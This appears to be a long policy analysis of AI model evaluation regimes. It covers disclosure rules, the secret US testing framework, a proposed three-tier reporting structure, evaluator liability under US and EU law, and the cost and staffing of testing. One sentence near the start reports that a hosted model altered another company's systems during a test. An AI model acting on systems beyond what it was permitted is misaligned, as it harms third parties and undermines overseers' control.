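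Voluntary disclosure can also come late. MacCarthy points out that Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers on 9 July and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during a test. Because the model was hosted, Meta could still have restricted access at that point. Had Meta published the weights in July, the disclosure would have come 27 days after the release, too late to affect it.

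The EU code of practice requires much more disclosure to the regulator than to the public. A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model by the time of release. The signatory must attach any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used none. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it has an interim one. That is generous for open-weight models, because their release can't be reversed.

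Under the code, signatories must publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove security details and trade secrets, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. A developer could therefore follow the code and release open weights without publishing any account of the tests.

### The secret framework of August 2026

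The American framework for voluntary testing is more secretive than any of these. President Trump's June order classified both the benchmark and the capability threshold, which is to be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order did not classify the framework itself, which policymakers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

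Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say that a review happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so and called the process "productive".

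Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on the group's website, argued that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. The first batch of documents ran to 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance.

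The group then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's index by the small website Bot Mutiny, lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

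The government is withholding the framework mainly on national security grounds, under an exemption that applies only to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The seven pages may quote the secret threshold, but officials could black out that number and release the rest. They maintain that no part can reasonably be separated. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

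Critics came from both left and right. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in an essay that also ran in Homeland Security Newswire as *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that people want an evaluation because it provides a second opinion on a developer's claims. If the evaluation is hidden, they have to take the word of both the developer and the evaluator. Secrecy also invites suspicion, he argues, because an approval may look like a favour and a restriction like the one on Fable 5 may look like revenge. He accepts that some details could help attackers, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria.

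Other critics worry about competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* adds that firms without a briefing may stay out because they know too little about the reviews. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was a "de facto licensing regime".

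The White House answers that national-security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That justifies keeping some tests secret but gives little reason to withhold the rest of the framework. A columnist at Semafor suspects instead that officials have not yet worked out much worth withholding. The document's length, seven pages, is consistent with that explanation.

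Secrecy would be harder to defend in a mandatory scheme than in a voluntary one, because a company couldn't decline a review whose terms it hadn't seen. If publishing a covered model without clearance can mean prison, developers must be able to find out which models are covered, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair notice. Private briefings would probably miss some developers, such as start-ups that publish all their weights. If the decisive benchmark has to stay classified, the regulator can set a lower threshold on an open test, publish it, and require developers to submit every model that scores above it.

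### A rule with three tiers

Sexton wants mandatory vetting to be as transparent as practicable while also drawing on classified information. A statute could achieve both by dividing each report into three parts:

| Part | Contents | Readers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Evaluator, dates and hash; verdict and legal limit; attacker's budget and types of test; main scores with their uncertainty; any dissent | Everyone | On the day the weights come out, or within 60 days of an adverse finding |
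| Restricted annex | Full scores and logs; fine-tuning recipes; samples of dangerous output | Regulator, developer, other accredited evaluators | When testing ends; review for publication every six months |
| Classified annex | Secret tests and their results; relevant intelligence | Cleared officials, a few cleared developer staff, congressional committees, a reviewing judge | When testing ends; review every year |

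The 60 days give the developer time to repair the model. In the earlier calendar, the retest ends 48 days after the flag, so one summary could cover both the flagged and repaired versions. The regulator should publish sooner if the developer offers the flagged model as a hosted service, because customers are already relying on it. A developer that withdraws a model partway through the evaluation should still appear in a summary. Otherwise, developers could withdraw models to hide bad results.

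The summary should leave out a barred model's exact scores if they would mainly interest people who might steal the model, and should say only in broad bands how far it exceeded the limit. The summary can include the exact scores once the regulator accepts that comparable weights are public. Biological protocols should stay restricted even then, because written instructions can still be harmful after a similar model is released.

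Software flaws need a separate timetable. If a model finds an unknown flaw during testing, the evaluator should tell the software's maker at once and delay publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. The 30-day wait has become more important now that GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack.

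The summary should avoid the word "safe", because a judgment that a model is safe is, in Sexton's words, "an assessment, not a scientific fact". It should instead state which limit the model stayed under and against what kind of attacker, particularly as customers may later rely on the summary in court.

### Corrections and dissent

Developers should see the draft before publication, because evaluators may have used the wrong settings or included a trade secret without noticing. Five business days would be enough to point out such errors. The regulator should receive the draft at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act requires for IVO reports.

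OpenAI reviewed METR's post on gpt-oss before publication, which shows why developer review needs rules. METR kept its conclusions, but a less established evaluator might have conceded something important. The law could allow developers to request changes only to correct factual errors or to protect trade secrets and security, and require the regulator to settle disputes and record every request. A developer that disagrees with the evaluator's judgment could add a short reply. The US Government Accountability Office follows a similar process, sending draft reports to the agencies it examines and printing their comments with the final version.

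Evaluators also need protection when a summary misstates their findings. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that findings could be "altered or muted". In April CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired. Supporters think closeness to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, but neither would protect an employee who objects to a misleading summary.

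A legislature could borrow a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff can file a formal "differing professional opinion" for a panel to review. For model evaluations, a dissenter should be able to attach a page to the public summary, anonymously if they wish. The regulator could remove classified details from that page but could not hide that someone had dissented. A dissenter whose whole objection is classified could take it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

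Staff at private labs would need the same right, along with protection from dismissal. Charnock and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements are a normal safeguard in this work, so the statute should make them unenforceable against anyone who reports a concern to the regulator. The regulator should receive any dissent before the clearance takes effect.

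## Whether evaluators are liable for models they clear

Suppose a licensed private lab tests an open-weight model's hacking ability and finds it within the legal limit. The developer publishes the cleared weights in March. In June, a stranger fine-tunes them on records of real break-ins and uses the altered model to shut down a hospital's computers. Two patients die, the hospital loses $30 million, and one of its suppliers loses $2 million in orders. Nobody can find the attacker, so the families, the hospital and the supplier sue the lab.

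No court appears to have decided a case like this. In the United States, the victims would normally have to prove negligence, which means showing that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

### Whether a private lab owes a duty to strangers

The victims had no contract with the lab. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, deals with this situation. Someone who provides a service to a client, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people, can be liable if carelessness leads to physical harm. At least one of three further conditions must hold:

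- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victims.
- The harm happened because the client or the victims relied on the service.

Careless inspectors often escape the first condition by arguing that they merely failed to reduce a danger that already existed. That argument is weak if the law requires developers to keep weights private until the evaluator clears the model, because the evaluator's mistake allowed the developer to publish them. It is much stronger if the developer could have ignored the evaluator's finding. Victims might also satisfy the third condition by showing that the developer cut short its own tests because the evaluator was running them.

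A published clearance could create a separate duty to people who read it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman said she had bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and then slipped on a vinyl floor. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, for negligent misrepresentation. This precedent would help a clinic that chose the model because of its clearance and was harmed by using it, but it does little for the patients' families, who had probably never heard of the model.

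The supplier has the weakest claim because it lost only money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender relied on that certification. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, but left open a claim for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That concern is stronger for open weights, since anyone can copy them and use them for years. The hospital's claim falls between the supplier's and the families' because it is uncertain whether disabled computers count as physical damage.

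### Breach, causation and the attacker's crime

An attack carried out with a cleared model does not prove that the evaluator was careless, because a dangerous model can pass a competent test. The victims would need to show what a reasonable evaluator would have done differently. If the regulations required adversarial fine-tuning and the evaluator skipped it, that would be strong evidence of a breach of duty. If the evaluator chose one respectable method of attacking the model over another during testing, it probably was not negligent.

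Causation is harder to prove. Victims would have to show that a careful test would probably have found the danger, that an adverse finding would probably have kept the weights private, and that the attacker would probably not have succeeded with another model. If the chances are 80, 75 and 80 percent and the steps are independent, each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is 48 percent (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8). A court might therefore find for the victims if it judged the steps separately but not if it judged them together. If equally capable weights were already public, the lab would have a strong defence.

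The lab would also argue that the stranger's crime broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this argument. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to hold fertiliser makers liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, whose perpetrators had turned fertiliser products into an explosive. But section 449 of the Restatement makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Unlike a fertiliser company, which sells to farmers, an evaluator has the job of working out what a criminal could do with the weights, so it can hardly argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

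How much the model was altered could still matter. If the regulations required the evaluator to imitate an attacker with $2 million and the stranger who altered the model spent $20 million, the evaluator could fairly say that the attack was outside the test it had to run. A published figure for the attacker's budget would therefore also help define the evaluator's legal responsibility.

### The breast-implant cases against TÜV Rheinland

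European courts have spent years on a similar dispute. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under EU law. PIP went bankrupt after French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, and many patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in damages in the German courts. They referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients. But the certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the implants or examine the company's business records. If evidence suggested that the implants might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. National law would decide whether patients could claim damages.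 Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to an appeals court in Paris, which found TÜV negligent in 2021. A central issue was whether TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

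These cases show that a certifier can be liable even if its client deceived it, at least if it missed a warning sign. They also show that victims sue certifiers because the company most to blame may have no money left. An IVO that reviews a developer's safety framework under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as TÜV, which had approved a quality system. An evaluator with access to the model's weights would find it harder to blame missing evidence. The EU has since added surprise inspections to its medical device rules, and setting a certifier's duties this way is better than leaving courts to infer them after a disaster.

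### Suing a government evaluator

If CAISI or the NSA had cleared the model, the families would have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The act lets people sue over federal employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law, so the questions about section 324A would arise again. A judge would decide the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages.

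The act's discretionary-function exception would be the government's main defence. The Supreme Court explained it in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), in which a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data and another had approved a batch that failed safety standards. The Court said the exception protects the government only if the officials had a choice to make and the choice was of a kind that depends on public policy. Officials have no choice when a rule tells them exactly what to do, so the Court allowed the family's case to continue.

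The wording of an evaluation law would therefore largely determine whether victims could sue the government. If the statute requires tests on the final weights and CAISI clears a model without running them, *Berkovitz* helps the victims. If the statute tells CAISI to use "appropriate" methods, the government will say that CAISI's choice of tests was a policy judgment. Agencies could respond by keeping their own rules vague.

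A regulator would be especially well protected from liability for spot checks. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred claims that federal officials had certified aircraft without inspecting them properly. The officials had relied on manufacturers to follow the rules and checked only part of their work, and the Court treated the choice of how to use limited staff as a policy decision. A regulator that repeats one in five private tests could make the same argument if it were sued over a test it didn't repeat.

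Other limits would protect the government. The act excludes claims based on misrepresentation, so victims could not sue merely because a published clearance was misleading. It also excludes injuries suffered abroad, which matters because people anywhere can download the model. If the decisive tests were classified, the government might refuse to produce the evidence needed to prove negligence. Since few victims would win in court, a legislature that wants them to have a remedy should probably create a compensation fund.

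### What the American bills and laws provide

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would give private evaluators (IVOs) broad protection. An IVO that had a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims for losses caused by "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of that model. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. A business that lost only money or property could not sue. Victims could not demand documents from the IVO until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

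The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that harm would probably outweigh the benefit. A lab that lazily copied an old report would probably not meet this definition. The 2005 law also set up a fund to compensate injured patients, but the bill creates none for victims of an AI attack. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the IVOs' duties but leaves out their immunity.

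Oddly, the immunity covers only catastrophic risks, which start at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The hospital attack is far smaller, so the families could apparently sue the IVO for ordinary negligence under state law. If the same model had killed 60 people, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct. A court might read the clause more broadly, but Congress should fix the wording. The compliance auditors the bill also requires get no immunity, however large the harm.

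Illinois, by contrast, leaves the matter to existing law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives private people no new right to sue over violations but preserves their rights and remedies under other laws. Its main provisions neither shield auditors nor make them liable. It requires audits to meet generally accepted standards, which a court could use to judge whether an auditor was careful. Victims of an attack would still struggle to show that a flawed review of a company's paperwork led to it.

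California's SB 813 was originally meant to protect developers from liability, but it became law without that protection. Under the original plan, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification by a state-approved private body would have given developers a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

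The committee objected that the defence would also protect companies that used a certified model carelessly. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the software's developer. The committee also expected developers to do the minimum needed for a certificate, and certifiers to compete by lowering their standards.

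CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions, which steadily reduced the protection:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | No special effect described |
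| Signed September 2026 | Audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The January row is based on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), although that document's cost estimate still mentions the earlier presumption. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate IVOs, but nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause does not require the developer to have passed, so victims could presumably use an unfavourable audit as evidence too. The clause covers people who develop, modify or use AI, and the act gives IVOs no immunity. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect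 on 1 January.

### How liability would change an evaluator's behaviour

Full immunity would attract evaluators to a market that barely exists. It would also remove a reason for them to look hard for problems, particularly if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Loss of licence is a weak threat while evaluators are scarce, and it doesn't compensate victims.

Ordinary negligence liability gives evaluators a reason to keep good records and run thorough tests, but it could also make them too cautious. Victims can sue over a mistaken clearance, while a mistaken adverse finding mostly harms the developer and users who never get the model. An evaluator worried about lawsuits would therefore fail borderline models. Developers who dispute a finding should get a quick retest, not a right to sue for lost profits, because that right would push evaluators back towards approving everything.

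Unlimited liability might also attract evaluation labs too small to pay the damages. Suppose an evaluation earns a lab $500,000 in profit and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a negligent clearance that leads to $1 billion of harm. The expected liability is $1 million, twice the profit. A large firm able to pay would stay out of the market or raise its price. A small lab with $20 million in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it might take the work. After a disaster, the victims would recover at most 2 percent of their losses from the small lab.

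| Rule | Most the lab's victims could collect from a $1 billion attack | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing | More labs enter; rubber-stamping is cheap |
| Unlimited negligence liability | $20 million from the small lab | Wealthy labs leave or become over-cautious; poorly funded ones stay |
| Negligence liability capped at $100 million, with insurance | $100 million | Labs can stay if insurers offer cover; careless ones pay more |
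| Loss of licence only | Nothing | Labs fear an obvious scandal more than a hidden error |

Capped liability with compulsory insurance looks best. In the example, the insurer's expected payout is $100,000 per evaluation. If it charged $200,000 to cover uncertainty and costs, the lab would still keep $300,000 of its profit. EU rules already require medical device certifiers to carry liability insurance unless a member state takes on the liability. In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 caps the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products at the amount of insurance the government requires them to buy.

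The liability cap should apply to the combined total of all claims from one clearance, since thousands of people could misuse the same weights. Insurance cover should continue for several years after the evaluation lab stops doing evaluations, because many professional policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. The lab should also pay the first part of any loss, perhaps $2 million, so that its insurer doesn't bear the whole loss. A lab that knowingly falsified a result should lose the cap.

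Insurers have almost no claims history to use in pricing cover for AI evaluators. Car insurers learn which drivers are dangerous from frequent small claims, but an AI evaluator might have no claims for ten years and then a huge one. Early premiums could be arbitrary, or nobody might offer cover. The government could act as the insurer of last resort for the first few years and charge more to evaluators that do badly in proficiency trials.

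The developer should not be allowed to cover the evaluation lab's losses. US securities regulators have long held that an auditor is not independent if its client promises to pay for the auditor's negligence. The same rule makes sense here, because a lab that expects its client to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them and more reason to keep the client happy.

### Whether clearance should help the developer in court

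The families could also sue the developer, which would cite its clearance in its defence. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, since a careful company might have done more. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing lawsuits, told the Senate committee that courts could therefore consider good certification standards without a new defence. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly change this, because it offers assessed developers no safe harbour and preserves state laws that apply to everyone.

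The strongest precedent for more protection comes from medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused that protection to a device that went through a quicker review, which took officials an average of about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. A 20-day test of a new kind of model, using methods that experts still dispute, does not yet deserve that protection.

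Supporters of the original SB 813 wanted to reward developers for volunteering for evaluation. Under a mandatory law, developers have to submit their models anyway, so a safe harbour would lead to little extra testing. It could still make sense for a developer below the coverage threshold that volunteers for the full evaluation. Even then, a presumption of reasonable care that victims can rebut would be enough.

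Voluntary clearance can also hurt developers that don't seek it. BSA, a software trade group, warned that SB 813 could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated independent verification organization (IVO) even where other checks suit them better. A jury might treat a small developer as careless because it never sought an evaluation, even though the law did not require one. The statute should say that a lack of clearance is not evidence of negligence when the model was outside the statute's scope.

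For covered models, a clearance should count as evidence only for the exact weights and risks that the evaluator tested. Passing a hacking test, for example, is not evidence that the developer was careful about biological risks. The developer should lose the benefit of the clearance if it withheld training records or failed to report a new attack method before publication. Victims should be able to see the restricted parts of the evaluation under a protective order, or they would have to dispute a clearance without knowing how the evaluator reached it.

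## Paying for and staffing the evaluations

Second tests, secure computing clusters and insurance all cost money, and few people know how to attack a large model well. The total cost depends first on how many open-weight models developers release.

### How many models would need testing

The 37 open-weight families in the review by Paskov and colleagues came out over 16 months, or about 2.3 a month and 28 a year. If each family takes one team six weeks, an average of 3.2 teams are busy at any time (2.3 families a month × 1.4 months). If the work takes 30 days, the average falls to 2.3.

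Hiring for the average would not be enough, because releases don't arrive evenly. If developers submit models at random times, the number of evaluations under way follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting independent events:

| Evaluations under way | Share of the time, at 30 days each | Share of the time, at six weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 20% | 40% |
| More than 4 | 8% | 22% |
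| More than 5 | 3% | 10% |
| More than 6 | 1% | 4% |

These figures assume that a team is always free to start. When none is, the next model has to wait. With four teams and six-week evaluations, standard queueing formulas suggest that more than half of developers would have to wait, and the average delay across all models would be about two weeks. With six teams, about one developer in eight would wait, and the average delay would be roughly a day. Real releases probably bunch together more than these formulas assume, because developers time launches to respond to their rivals.

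A legal threshold might cover far fewer models. If it covered one family in four, about seven families a year would need evaluation, which would occupy 0.8 of a team on average. But two or more evaluations would overlap 19 percent of the time, so the scheme would still need two teams.

The workload would also grow because a model family often contains several sizes, some of which would need their own tests. Models that fail would need retesting after repair. If a third of evaluations led to a retest half as long as the original, the workload would rise by about 17 percent.

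Forecasts of how many open-weight models will be released are unreliable. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) was tracking 96 models in September, 51 percent of them open in some form, and noted that developers change their minds about openness from one version to the next. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then published gpt-oss. A regulator that hired enough staff to evaluate 28 model families a year could easily receive 15 or 50.

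### What one evaluation might cost

The best public figures for staff costs come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated in May 2026 what CAISI would need to do its job. IFP put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. This assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration.

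The estimate below combines that figure with UK AISI's cost of about $46 for a long simulated attack. The team sizes, number of runs, fine-tuning budgets and price of the biology work are assumptions.

| Item | Cheap screen | Full evaluation | How calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $81,000 | $323,000 | Four people for three weeks; eight people for six weeks |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | Assumed attacker's budget |
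| Simulated attacks | $14,000 | $92,000 | 300 runs; 2,000 runs |
| Biology specialists | None | $200,000 | Assumed contract to write and grade tests |
| Total | $115,000 | $1.6 million | |

Fine-tuning makes up more than 60 percent of the evaluation's full price, so the total depends mostly on the attacker budget the regulator chooses. With an attacker budget of $5 million, the evaluation would cost $5.6 million.

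The deadline also affects how many accelerators the evaluator needs. To use $1 million of computing (500,000 accelerator-hours) in 20 days, the evaluator needs about 1,040 accelerators running around the clock, several times the number needed to fit a trillion-parameter model in memory for training. Few evaluators could keep a secure cluster of that size busy for the rest of the year, which is another reason to let the developer carry out the first round of adversarial training.

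Laboratory trials would cost much more than the biology work in the table. A trial with 400 volunteers, as in the earlier example, would cost $2 million if pay, supervision and materials came to $5,000 per volunteer, which is a guess. The regulator would have to pay for these trials separately, every year or two, and use the results for many models.

The secure building is another large expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with high-security computing facilities, at a setup cost of $155 million to $275 million. Spread over five years at 28 evaluations a year, that adds $1.1 million to $2 million to the cost of each. Each evaluation's share would actually be smaller, because the centre would also use the building for other research.

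Leaving the building aside, 28 full evaluations a year would cost about $45 million.

### What the testing bodies have now

CAISI could not pay for the evaluations. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan, which covers two years, from a government technology fund. At $350,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computing.

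Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right number. The committee's record shows that he also withdrew an amendment to let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its work.

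The June discussion draft would have authorised that larger sum for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Sexton wants at least that much whether CAISI tests models itself or leaves the work to IVOs. He notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to President Trump, has asked for the same.

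Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. A separate appropriations act has to provide the money, and Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the government was funded by a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

| Body or proposal | Annual budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
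| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | FedScoop; IFP |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | IFP |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | IFP |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | FedScoop |
| Enlarged CAISI | $67 million to $155 million, plus setup | Federation of American Scientists |

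Even IFP's larger version might not cover the evaluations described here. It includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, enough for about 39 people, but six teams of eight would require 48. IFP also sets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $5.7 million a year, which would pay for five or six of the 28 fine-tuning runs at $1 million each. IFP was estimating the cost of the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, which recommends evaluations but doesn't require them before release.

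Britain spends much more. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million allocation for the institute in the government's 2025 multi-year settlement. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, so running six evaluations at once would occupy nearly half of them and interrupt much of its research. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure reflects the size of the American budget more than the cost of testing, since a model takes the same work to test in either country.

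### An office with no budget

The FRONTIER Act would make the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for running most of its scheme, but the July text creates the post in a single line of its definitions section. It has no section setting up the office, authorises no money for it and gives it no special hiring powers. The Under Secretary could charge fees to cover the cost of handling large developers' disclosure statements, but would have very little other power to raise money. The June draft, which relied on CAISI instead, included funding, the power to pay experts above the civil-service scale and broader authority to charge fees.

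Critics of the change expect the new office to start unprepared, and the timetable supports that concern. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules for IVOs, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, define which modifications count and open confidential reporting channels. If finding an appointee took 60 days and hiring the first specialists took another 90, only 30 days would remain for this work.

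The office would need people to examine applicants, read the IVOs' reports every six months and notice when a test is poor. The bill's supporters could reply that the office can be small because private evaluators would do the expensive work, but without technical staff it would probably end up relying on the IVOs to explain their own mistakes.

### Who should pay

Taxpayer funding keeps developers' money out of the evaluator's budget, and it is the only practical way to pay for tests on Chinese models, whose developers won't pay. But it makes the budget depend on politics. IFP suggests that the administration could move money within NIST, whose main research account holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. However, MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 deal required congressional approval before an agency could move funds to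 create a programme or cut another programme's funding by more than 5 percent.

The obvious alternative is to charge a fee for each model. A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers who work to agreed deadlines. Congress introduced these fees in 1992 after complaints about slow reviews. The fees sped up reviews, but the agency now negotiates its goals with industry every five years and depends on the fees for a large part of its drug budget.

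Fees suit AI evaluations less well because so few evaluations take place. If releases fell from 28 model families a year to 14, fee income would halve but the evaluation teams would cost the same. The regulator would then have a financial reason to cover more models or keep developers happy. A flat fee also discourages developers from releasing small models, which are often the most useful to researchers.

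A levy on large developers would provide steadier funding. Suppose the scheme needs $45 million a year for evaluations and about $25 million to build new tests. The second figure is close to IFP's estimate for developing evaluations and standards. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A levy of 0.1 percent would cost a company at that threshold about $3.3 million a year, so 21 such companies would cover the full $70 million. There may not be 21, but the largest developers spend many times the minimum, so a lower rate would probably be enough.

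Companies that never publish weights would object to paying for tests of other companies' open-weight models. Their objection is reasonable if the law covers only open-weight releases, but weaker if the same evaluators also test closed models or share tests that every developer can use. Developers could pay an annual levy to maintain evaluation capacity and an hourly rate for work on a particular model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its licensees in both ways. An hourly rate also encourages developers to hand over working software and complete records, because delays would increase their bill.

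Direct payment to a private lab, as in the FRONTIER Act, needs no public money and lets the number of testers grow with demand. Its main drawback is the conflict of interest described earlier. A public fund could reduce that conflict with little extra staff.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Effect on non-profit and academic releasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Covers foreign models | Budget depends on Congress | None |
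| Fee per model | Users of the service pay | Income swings with releases | Could stop a release |
| Levy on large developers | Steady income | Companies pay for rivals' tests | None below the threshold |
| Direct payment to a lab | Capacity can grow quickly | Conflict of interest | Could stop a release |

Most universities and non-profits would never train a model large enough to be covered. But a small group could meet a capability trigger by distilling a stronger model or training heavily on one subject, and a $1.6 million bill might exceed the cost of the whole project. The regulator should screen such models for free and pay for the full evaluation if one is needed. The waiver should depend on who funded the training. Otherwise, a large company could get a publicly funded evaluation by giving its model to a friendly non-profit to release.

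The best mix is probably a levy to fund the standing teams, hourly charges paid by large developers, and public money for evaluating foreign models and for classified work. The statute must also let the office keep what it collects, because money a federal agency receives normally goes to the Treasury.

### Recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July that it is hard to recruit testing experts who would "easily make more money" in the private sector, according to FedScoop's paraphrase. Leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times the $195,200 in IFP's estimate. IFP says team leaders would need pay above the normal federal limit, which existing rules for senior scientists allow.

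Turnover at the top makes it harder to recruit specialists who could work at AI companies instead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months. AP found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was filling in. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report in October that three more senior officials would go to work for the President's advisers. The White House said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

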